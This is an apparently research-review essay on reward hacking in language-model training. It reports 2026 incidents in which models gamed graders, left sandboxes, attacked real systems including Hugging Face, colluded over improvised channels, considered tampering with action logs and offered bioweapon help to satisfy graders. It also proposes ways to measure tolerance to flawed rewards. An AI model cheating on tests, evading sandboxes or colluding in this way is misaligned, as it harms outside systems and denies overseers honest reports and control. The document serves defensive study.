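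Inoculation can also make a model more likely to comply with prompts that ask for the unwanted behaviour, as it did in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. One of the two, Qwen 2.5 7B, hacked more when told to hack and became more likely to follow other harmful instructions. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such requests.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude from their test that the hacking depended on the prompt and was not deeply internalised. But they tested the inoculated models by removing the instruction, which may not be enough to show this. The inoculated GPT-4.1 also seemed much safer under the standard tests, yet it misbehaved when other instructions replaced the one that had been removed.

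## What AI laboratories found in their own training in 2026

Most of the experiments so far used small or open models, trained briefly on one kind of task. Commercial developers train much larger models on many kinds of tasks, each with its own environment and grader, and fix some of the faults during training. Outsiders had little evidence from that kind of training until the summer of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each had to explain why models under test had attacked real computer systems. Both companies looked for causes in their reinforcement learning and found tasks that had rewarded cheating.

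### Faulty environments at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that in February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, the company noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from other training prompts that did mention one. The model had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint that predated both habits. Comments don't affect whether a program runs, so a sealed programming test would have missed the notes to the reviewer.

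By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software behind them and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix.

That figure covers faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration, and Anthropic gives no breakdown. It is not a false-positive rate or a count of exploitable environments. Anthropic also admits that its checks missed some flawed environments and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings.

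If a tenth of the environments were faulty, a model that could not identify them would seldom earn more reward by cheating. But a model that inspects its surroundings can often identify them.

Anthropic says it has found that environments that are open to cheating, and those that a model cannot solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, but it doesn't say by how much. It also doesn't say which algorithm it uses. Under GRPO, the second kind would matter because the only rewarded answer in a group gets a large advantage, and in these environments that answer is always a cheat.

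### A model trained on 80 hackable environments

Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 of its own faulty environments to see what training without quality control would produce. In each case, either a model had hacked the environment during a real training run or reviewers had found that it could be hacked. Unlike the loopholes in most academic experiments, these were accidental. The resulting model is the reward-seeking model from the company's August risk report.

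Anthropic then tested the model in simulations, where another language model generated the result of every action. The model tried to leave its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. In the same cybersecurity simulations, neither the version of the model from before the hacking training nor any of several publicly available Claude models misbehaved to the same degree.

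In September Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model could not complete its task honestly, and Anthropic made the steps of the attack easy so that the test would measure willingness, not skill. The model trained on hackable environments carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs (error bar roughly 26 to 52 per cent), while eight production models never did.

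This is the best evidence that the small-scale results on cheating carry over to a frontier model, because Anthropic changed the training and observed the effect. But the earlier snapshot had received less training of every kind, and the production models had received different training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the hacking. Isolating it would require a baseline trained on the same 80 tasks with the loopholes closed. And since Anthropic picked all 80 environments for their faults, the result doesn't show what would happen with a mixture in which a tenth of the environments were faulty.

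The result also qualifies the view that reward hacking leaves a model's character intact. According to the risk report, this model was not broadly misaligned but would help with biological weapons. Both can be true if the model does harm mainly when it expects its score to depend on doing so. A developer who tested such a model only in ordinary conversation could easily conclude that it was safe.

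### What rose during OpenAI's training

The real attack on Hugging Face happened in July 2026, during an internal evaluation of cybersecurity skills. An unreleased research model carried out most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns of misalignment that contributed: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents adopting one another's goals.

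OpenAI went back over the models' training to trace where these came from, using automated monitors that read the models' reasoning. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. In another, the agent had to publish a post with a specified update time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent went outside the interface, changed the time and earned the reward. Both rewards were false positives, and a model can repeat the approach on other tasks.

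Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. Probing of systems outside the task also became more common in one of those runs. Most of the cheating was mundane, such as finding the answer on a public website or in a project's version history. OpenAI concedes that cheating is hard to define, because a developer sometimes wants an agent to find a hidden shortcut.

Some OpenAI models learn to work together through an official collaboration tool, and OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication arose when agents without the tool generalised from this and improvised their own channels. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. If OpenAI is right, this behaviour began with a correct reward for a useful skill, and better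 verifiers on the collaboration tasks would not have prevented it.

Developers also want persistence. The evaluation that led to the attack had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were also more likely to join in. This pattern matches the three-strategy example, in which exploits spread fastest where honest work earns no reward, although a task that no model has solved may still be possible.

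OpenAI says only that reinforcement of this cheating "may have contributed" to the research model's later behaviour, and it blames the incident on a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. The rate of cheating rose while training rewarded it, but that rise doesn't show how much less the model would have misbehaved in July if OpenAI had closed the loopholes.

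The measured hack rate also depended heavily on the setting. The evaluation ran without the instructions and safeguards that accompany OpenAI's products. When OpenAI later used the same evaluation to test how readily a model would compromise infrastructure, using ChatGPT's production software and system prompt could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

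OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, spent six days working at the company. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

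In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many agents were already sure their task was impossible. They had found ways to produce the required answer, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it and wanted to make a cheat look legitimate.

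OpenAI's other account of the incident also describes this preoccupation with the scorer, but adds that the company's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents had spent days trying to satisfy a grader that existed only in their reasoning, which could not have raised their scores. This is better evidence of reward-seeking than the hack rates in most small experiments, because a model can use a memorised trick without a theory of the grader. The agents' behaviour is also consistent with Yudelson and Ivanov's suspicion that more capable models might develop the general drive for reward that theirs lacked. The July agents are not an isolated case, since OpenAI reports that, without special prompting, training checkpoints of several frontier models reason about what the grader will reward.

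Reward-seeking explains only part of what the agents did. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group, which a model that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do. In many cases the sacrifice was small, because other agents recruited volunteers who had little of their budget left or who believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Even so, Wijk and colleagues attribute part of the behaviour to a general inclination to help peers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active at its height soon took part, though OpenAI quotes a few that refused.

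At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, never about fooling people. This fits the pursuit of a good score better than scheming against developers, although the result for Hugging Face was the same either way.

The investigators had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI. But the earlier training incidents were outside the scope of their investigation, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Their work therefore supports an account of what the agents were trying to do in July, but the explanation of how training made them that way comes only from OpenAI.

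### An audit that gave no warning

Investigators can also reach wrong conclusions by trusting a model's written reasoning. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated.

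In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It had replayed parts of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behavior changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing.

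Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has since built tests of this kind. In one, the model can complete an exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. In another, it can finish a programming task only by crossing its sandbox's boundary.

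| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but took a severely harmful action in a third of the exercises. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, but Sonnet 4.6 is higher in the company's chart. All eight models, including Mythos 5, scored zero on the simulated attack on Hugging Face, so a developer who had run only that simulation would have found nothing wrong with the model that did worst in the exercises.

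The percentages come from simulations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke the models, so they do not estimate how often these models misbehave in use. A model that wrote that its surroundings were simulated was correct.

Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training. Its classifiers flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 1.7 to 4.1 per cent of training episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. The most common form, found in 42 per cent of Mythos 5's flagged episodes, was arguing that the tests would not check for a violation. The rates stayed flat or fell, whereas a flawed reward might be expected to make such reasoning spread, as cheating did at OpenAI. Anthropic infers that its environments did not directly encourage the reasoning. It is also unsure how the mild forms relate to the severe form in the incident.

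Anthropic regrets one decision about Mythos 5. It had built a few training environments to teach appropriate limits. In some of them, it made an existing task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of the model with these environments and another without them, which was also penalized for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable. Its alignment scores were only slightly worse, within the normal variation between runs.

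Anthropic later took a checkpoint from midway through the training of Mythos 5 and continued training it with a broader set of these environments. A language model scored each version on 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, using a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and the version with the additional environments averaged 2.8. Anthropic now considers removing the environments a mistake. Its employees had preferred the version that was easier to use, and they had not seen the difference in disposition during ordinary use.

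OpenAI plans a similar remedy. It is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward the agent for stopping safely when a task is broken. This gives an agent facing an impossible task an honest alternative to cheating that also earns a reward.

### Capable models with uncertain histories

None of these faults stopped the companies from producing very capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks for Mythos Preview, whose training included the habits that Anthropic rolled back. This fits the idea that capability can survive a flawed reward that harms disposition. It is only weak evidence that the flaws did not reduce capability, because neither company has published results for the same model trained without them. Most of Anthropic's environments were also unflagged, and much of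 a model's ability comes from pre-training, which these graders do not affect.

A tendency to cheat can also make a model's capability hard to measure. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often in METR's tests that METR could not confidently assess its abilities. Model B in the earlier example could be scored fairly in a sealed environment, but an evaluator testing long, open-ended work has to give the model tools and freedom to act, which also give it opportunities to cheat.

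Almost all explanations of what went wrong in training still come from the companies that did the training. Anthropic believes its investment in cleaning up environments is a major reason its production models behave better than the one trained on 80 faulty environments. It suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ on the sandbox test, but has not confirmed this. Its newer models had both cleaner environments and more alignment training, so it is unclear which contributed more to their better results.

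Anthropic has also given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of its incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR could use this access to check the company's account of how its models behaved, but to check the company's explanation of why, it would also need the training environments and a way to retrain a model without the faults.

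## Which measurements could show tolerance, and of what

Showing that training tolerates flawed rewards requires comparing a model trained with the flaws to one trained without them. The result can differ between capability and disposition, because a share of faulty environments too small to hurt a model's skill may be enough to teach it to cheat.

### Two tolerances

Take one kind of flaw, such as test files that the model can edit, and suppose that a share s of the training environments has it. The capability tolerance for that flaw is the largest s at which the model's loss on clean tests stays below a margin set in advance. The disposition tolerance is the largest s at which the rise in some bad behaviour stays below a margin of its own. With C(s) for the success rate on clean tests, H(s) for the rate of the bad behaviour, and m_C and m_H for the margins, the conditions are

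upper bound on C(0) − C(s) < m_C

upper bound on H(s) − H(0) < m_H

The bound is the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval, so a harmful share would pass by luck at most about one time in twenty. A share should count only if every smaller share in the experiment passes too.

The table shows how the results for editable tests might look. The numbers are invented, and the margins are 2 points for capability and 1 point for the hack rate.

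| Environments with editable tests | Loss on sealed tests, in points (upper bound) | Rise in hack rate, in points (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 (1.3) | 0.2 (0.8) |
| 5% | 0.3 (1.5) | 4.0 (5.6) |
| 20% | 0.6 (1.8) | 31 (35) |
| 50% | 2.5 (3.7) | 62 (66) |

Here the capability tolerance is 20 per cent and the disposition tolerance is 1 per cent. A developer who knew only the capability tolerance might leave a fifth of the environments unrepaired and end up with a model that cheats about a third of the time.

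C(0) and H(0) come from the no-hack baseline, which must otherwise match the flawed run, including its tasks, prompts, number of steps and any KL penalty. The untrained model is a poor substitute because reinforcement learning can change behaviour without any hacking. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, for example, the baseline's behaviour drifted. For random errors and wrong answer keys, the baseline is the same training with correct rewards.

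### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A non-significant difference means only that the data do not rule out an effect of zero. Suppose a baseline model hacks in none of 50 attempts and a model trained on flawed rewards hacks in 3. The difference isn't significant (p is about 0.24), yet the data are compatible with a true rate as high as 15 per cent for the second model. Smaller experiments are less likely to find a significant difference, so researchers who want to show tolerance have an incentive to run them. Requiring the confidence bound to fall within a set margin reverses that incentive, because a small experiment gives a wide interval and fails to show tolerance.

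Plesner and colleagues note that a p-value of 0.309 for the difference in peak score at 15 per cent noise "does not establish equivalence". With an equivalence margin of 3 points, 20 per cent noise would pass, since its interval stops at a loss of 2.9 points, but 5 per cent noise would fail, since its interval extends to 4.3. Less noise is unlikely to do more damage, so chance variation between the few runs is the more likely reason.

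### How precisely a test can measure capability

A model that solves 80 per cent of the problems on a 500-problem test has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 points. The 95 per cent interval is therefore about 3.5 points either side of the score. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 2.5 points if their successes are unrelated. Even if both score exactly 80 per cent, the upper bound on the loss is about 4.2 points.

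Two models usually succeed and fail on many of the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem reduces the standard error. If they disagree on 10 per cent of the 500 problems, and each model solves half of those, the standard error of the difference falls to √(0.1/500), or 1.4 points, and the bound falls to 2.3 points. Getting the bound below 1 point would take about 2,700 problems with this paired comparison and about 8,700 without it.

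Those figures leave out the variation between training runs. The final scores of Plesner and colleagues' four runs without noise had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. More runs reduce this error but not the error from using a small set of problems, so an experiment needs enough runs and enough problems.

The margin should also be small compared with the gain from training. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 250 graduate-level science questions and tested it on 198 others. The score rose from 54.0 to 60.0 per cent with correct rewards and to 60.3 per cent with rewards reversed in 30 per cent of groups. This is weak evidence of tolerance, because correct rewards raised the score by only 6 points, and a score of 60 per cent on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the model answers each question once. With one run per setting, the reversed rewards could have removed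 much of the gain without the scores showing it.

The conclusion can also depend on the number of attempts. With 40 per cent of groups reversed, Plesner and colleagues' model solved 75.6 per cent of the programming problems on a single attempt, compared with about 81 per cent without noise, but it matched the baseline on pass@16, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If a model solves a problem in 40 per cent of attempts, its pass@16 on that problem is nearly 100 per cent, and if noise halves the success rate to 20 per cent, pass@16 is still 97 per cent. Pass@16 is therefore insensitive to a loss of reliability. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels raised success on one attempt but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, so both figures are needed.

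Whatever the number of attempts, the scores have to come from a verifier not used in training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) has a useful design for this. It trained four models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 1,461 programming tasks with a leaky evaluator, kept a strict evaluator for auditing, and defined a pass rate under each (ρ_L for the leaky one and ρ_S for the strict one).

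The strict rate measures capability. The gap ρ_L − ρ_S includes all undeserved reward, whatever its cause, so it can overstate the hack rate. When EleutherAI tracked a similar gap between an exploitable verifier and a secure one, many of the apparent hacks turned out to be honest attempts with bugs that the exploitable verifier had not tested for.

The test problems should be ones the model cannot have seen in pre-training, because Qwen could recite much of MATH-500. Tolerance found in one model family may be absent from another, as the results for Qwen and Llama showed, so a general claim should use the lowest tolerance measured among several families.

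### Hack rates in training and in new environments

The hack rate in the training environments shows whether a model uses an exploit where it earned reward for doing so, but not whether it has learned one trick or a wider habit. A rate of zero may mean only that the model has not found the exploit yet.

To measure the rate, researchers need a reliable way to recognise a hack. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants exploits in existing environments so that a program can detect their use with certainty, without a judge having to interpret the model's behaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the method from games to 89 command-line coding tasks. Because the program detects only the planted exploits, a model would look honest if it used a different exploit, or if it recognised the planted one as bait and avoided it.

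*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the ambiguity by making honest success impossible. It takes existing programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the description. In one task, the model must write a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. From 10 to 20 with k = 3, the answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test accepts only 3. The instructions tell the model to follow the description if the two conflict. The model can pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by changing the test or returning 3 for that input alone, so the pass rate on these tasks is the cheating rate.

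How often a model cheats depends heavily on the setting. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks adapted from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software projects, but on only 2.9 per cent of tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are self-contained puzzles. On puzzles with contradictory tests, its cheating rate was 92 per cent when the prompt told it to implement the function and pass all the tests, and 1 per cent when the prompt told it to stop and report any faulty test. Performance on the original puzzles did not differ significantly between the two prompts, so an ordinary benchmark score would not have shown which prompt led to more cheating.

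A tolerance measured for a model's dispositions holds only for the prompts, tools and task difficulty in the experiment. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models that almost never hacked on its standard tasks hacked more on harder versions, where honest solutions were less likely to succeed.

A pass on an impossible task shows that the model put the tests above its instructions. The motive could be a wish for reward, a habit of making tests pass, or a belief that the tests reflect what the user really needs. Zhong and colleagues also let models flag a faulty task and stop. This reduced GPT-5's cheating on altered SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Much of the two OpenAI models' cheating therefore seems to have depended on their having no acceptable way to give up.

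Different tests can give different results for the same training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained GPT-OSS 20B in some of Yudelson and Ivanov's hackable environments. Its hack rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, but only slightly on impossible SWE-bench tasks and on prompts from *School of Reward Hacks*. The researchers also trained versions that had first learned a written constitution with a rule against gaming evaluations. Those versions still learned to hack the impossible tasks, but hacked less than the ordinary model on the *School of Reward Hacks* prompts. A developer who tested only with those prompts might have concluded that the rule had worked.

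### Tests of reward-seeking

To test whether graders in general influence a model's behavior, researchers can change what it believes about them. Højmark and colleagues applied their method of paired invented documents to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then must either keep its promise or finish the job. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the job and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other copy had learned the reverse.

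The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time in the first case and 9 per cent in the second. An early checkpoint did so 40 and 24 per cent of the time. The gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training, so the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The model also increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership and an invented law on questions of coding style. Its choices between those other authorities changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply more responsive to documents of any kind.

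For coding style, Højmark and colleagues also calculate the grader gap in log-odds, a scale on which a rise from 1 to 5 per cent is as large as a rise from 50 to 84 per cent. The choice of scale matters when setting the margin for a disposition tolerance, because a margin of 1 percentage point would allow a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent, which makes the behaviour ten times as common.

Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times, and they acknowledge that a null result from this kind of test on a new model could mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the set-up is poor. They checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or the leadership. The method identified the right authority for all three on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks it indicated that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the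 grader. A claim of disposition tolerance therefore needs a positive control, a model known to have the disposition, to show that the test could have detected it.

They train the beliefs into the model because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may detect that it is being tested. In one such case, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style. An approval-seeking model would have reason to do the same, and would then look loyal to the user.

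Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Awareness alone is not misconduct, and Anthropic distinguishes nominal grader awareness from exploitative grader awareness, in which a model tries to take advantage of the grader. Even exploitative awareness does not show whether the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

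### Character tests and persistence

Tests of character and of behaviour in agentic tasks are the furthest from training on code. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted with fraud, mislabelled data or coached whistleblowers. These case studies show what a model can do in a scenario, but not how often it would do so in use. They also leave the motive unclear. For example, a model could coach a whistleblower out of a concern for the public that many people would admire in a person.

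The same training can improve a model's behavior on one test and worsen it on another. Khursheed and colleagues tested three constitution-trained models before any training on hackable environments. Two of them hacked less than the original model on *School of Reward Hacks* prompts but took harmful actions somewhat more often in an agentic test. In a single score combining both results, these changes would have partly cancelled out.

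Measuring persistence requires further training. After the flawed run, experimenters would train the affected model and its baseline on correct rewards for the same number of steps, then reopen the exploit and count the steps until each one hacks. A single measurement can mislead, because Golechha and colleagues saw one Olmo 32B run learn to hack and then stop, while some other models forgot how to hack and learned again.

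If hacking returned sooner in the affected model than in the baseline, either the technique or the inclination to use it would have survived the clean training. The experimenters could help separate the two by testing the model on unfamiliar exploits before reopening the old one, with and without a request to hack, as EleutherAI did. Hacking without a request would be a sign that some of the inclination remained.

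### Acts too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 300 independent trials. If the true rate of bad acts is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95 per cent confidence solves

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.01. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of trials. A rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 bad acts in a million tasks, and a developer who wanted to rule out more than one act in a million tasks would need about 3 million clean trials.

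The trials also have to be varied. If the 300 trials consist of 12 scenarios with 25 attempts each, they provide little evidence about other scenarios. If one scenario in 20 reliably triggers the behaviour, there is a 54 per cent chance (0.95^12) that none of the 12 does.

Missed detections raise the upper bound on the true rate further, to 3/(300c) if the monitor catches a fraction c of bad acts. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught only 42 to 65 per cent of cheating on impossible SWE-bench tasks. At those detection rates, the upper bound after 300 trials with no detected bad acts would be roughly 1.5 to 2.4 per cent.

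Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems shows how rare a serious act can be. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or about one in every 47,000. At that rate, a test with 300 trials would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including such an incident. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

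Researchers can make rare acts more common by designing scenarios that provoke them. This makes it easier to compare a flawed run with its baseline, but the resulting rates don't predict how often the acts will occur in ordinary use.

### Ways to misread a result

Flawed training can make a model incoherent, and some judges label incoherent answers as misaligned. If a fifth of a model's answers were gibberish and a judge marked a tenth of those as misaligned, a model with no bad intent would appear to have a misalignment rate of 2 per cent, and a loss of capability would look like a change in disposition. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), the judge labels degenerate answers separately from hacks. Discarding degenerate answers is riskier, because the flawed model and the baseline may produce different numbers of them, and the remaining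 samples would then no longer be comparable.

Each test should have its own margin, because an average can hide a serious change on one test, as it did with Frame Colleague in Golechha and colleagues' results. Tolerance requires the model to pass every test, so adding a test can only make the claim harder to establish. The usual worry that one of many tests will show an effect by chance therefore matters less here.

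A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of six open models differed between evaluations and other prompts, but their outputs only partly reflected this. The difference became sharper during post-training. Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested therefore gives only a lower bound on its awareness, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

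A matched baseline may not solve this problem, because training on a flawed grader could make a model more alert to graders. That model might then recognise the disposition tests more often than the baseline does, and therefore behave better on them. Researchers can try to manipulate this awareness directly. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* reports that changing a model's activations to represent automated grading more strongly was associated with lower agreeableness and higher Machiavellianism in its answers to personality questions. Weakening the representation made the model willing to give a better answer even when it would score lower. At least in that model, a test that suggests automated grading is not a neutral setting for measuring character.

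A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what it did. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained with a flawed reward for length wrote answers up to three times longer than the stated limit while reasoning mainly about how to stay within it. On coding tasks, some models' reasoning shrank to short, uninformative phrases. A stronger monitor helped only a little. Khursheed and colleagues also found that monitors caught a smaller share of hacks from their constitution-trained models than from the original model. If training with a rule against hacking makes the remaining hacks harder to catch, counting only the hacks a monitor catches will overstate the rule's benefit.

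The action should therefore determine whether a trial counts as a hack, and the reasoning can give clues to the motive. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found an explicit rationale in only 72 per cent of hacking episodes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* separately scores whether the model judges its solution to be correct, predicts what the grader will accept, and identifies a way to exploit the difference. A model that wrongly believes its program works would score high on the first and zero on the third. A deliberate hack would score high on the third if the model wrote down what it was doing.

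### One experiment with both outcomes

An experiment could measure both tolerances by training two model families on the same programming tasks, with one of five flaws in 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the environments. With a no-hack baseline, this makes 16 settings, and five runs per setting in each family would make 160 runs. Plesner and colleagues needed 64 GPU-hours per run, so at that rate the total would be about 10,000 GPU-hours. Deng and colleagues have already carried out 325 runs with smaller models.

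The experimenters would measure every trained model's capability with sealed problems, and its disposition with impossible tasks and unfamiliar exploits. They would repeat the disposition tests after a period of clean training. The table gives the most likely results, judging from earlier experiments.

| Flaw in the affected environments | Capability: score on sealed problems | Disposition: hacking in unseen environments |
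|---|---|---|
| The verifier gives random verdicts | Slower learning, with little final loss | Little or no rise |
| Some tests are missing, so certain bugs pass | Little loss | Little rise, unless hard-coding also passes |
| A test always demands a wrong output | Some loss, which further training does not repair | Uncertain, because only special-casing earns reward |
| Tests are editable, but the model cannot tell where | Little loss | A rise mainly if the model seldom solves the tasks honestly |
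| Tests are editable, and the model can tell where | Little loss | A rise even at 1 per cent, though a slow one |

Five runs might be enough to show tolerance in capability. With a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs, the upper bound on the loss would be about 1.5 points above the measured loss. Five runs could therefore show that the loss is under 2 points, if the true loss is close to zero and the test set is large.

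Measuring disposition takes more runs, because whether a model finds an exploit depends partly on luck. If none of five runs learned to hack, up to 45 per cent of such runs could still do so, by the same calculation as for rare acts. Bringing that figure below 10 per cent would take 29 runs without hacking. The extra runs would be most useful in the last row of the table, at a share of 1 per cent. As a positive control, the experimenters would also train a few models with the same exploit in every environment. If those models learned to hack and also hacked in unseen environments, while 29 runs at 1 per cent stayed within the margin on every disposition test, the experiment would be good evidence that training can tolerate a small share of exploitable environments without making the model more inclined to cheat.
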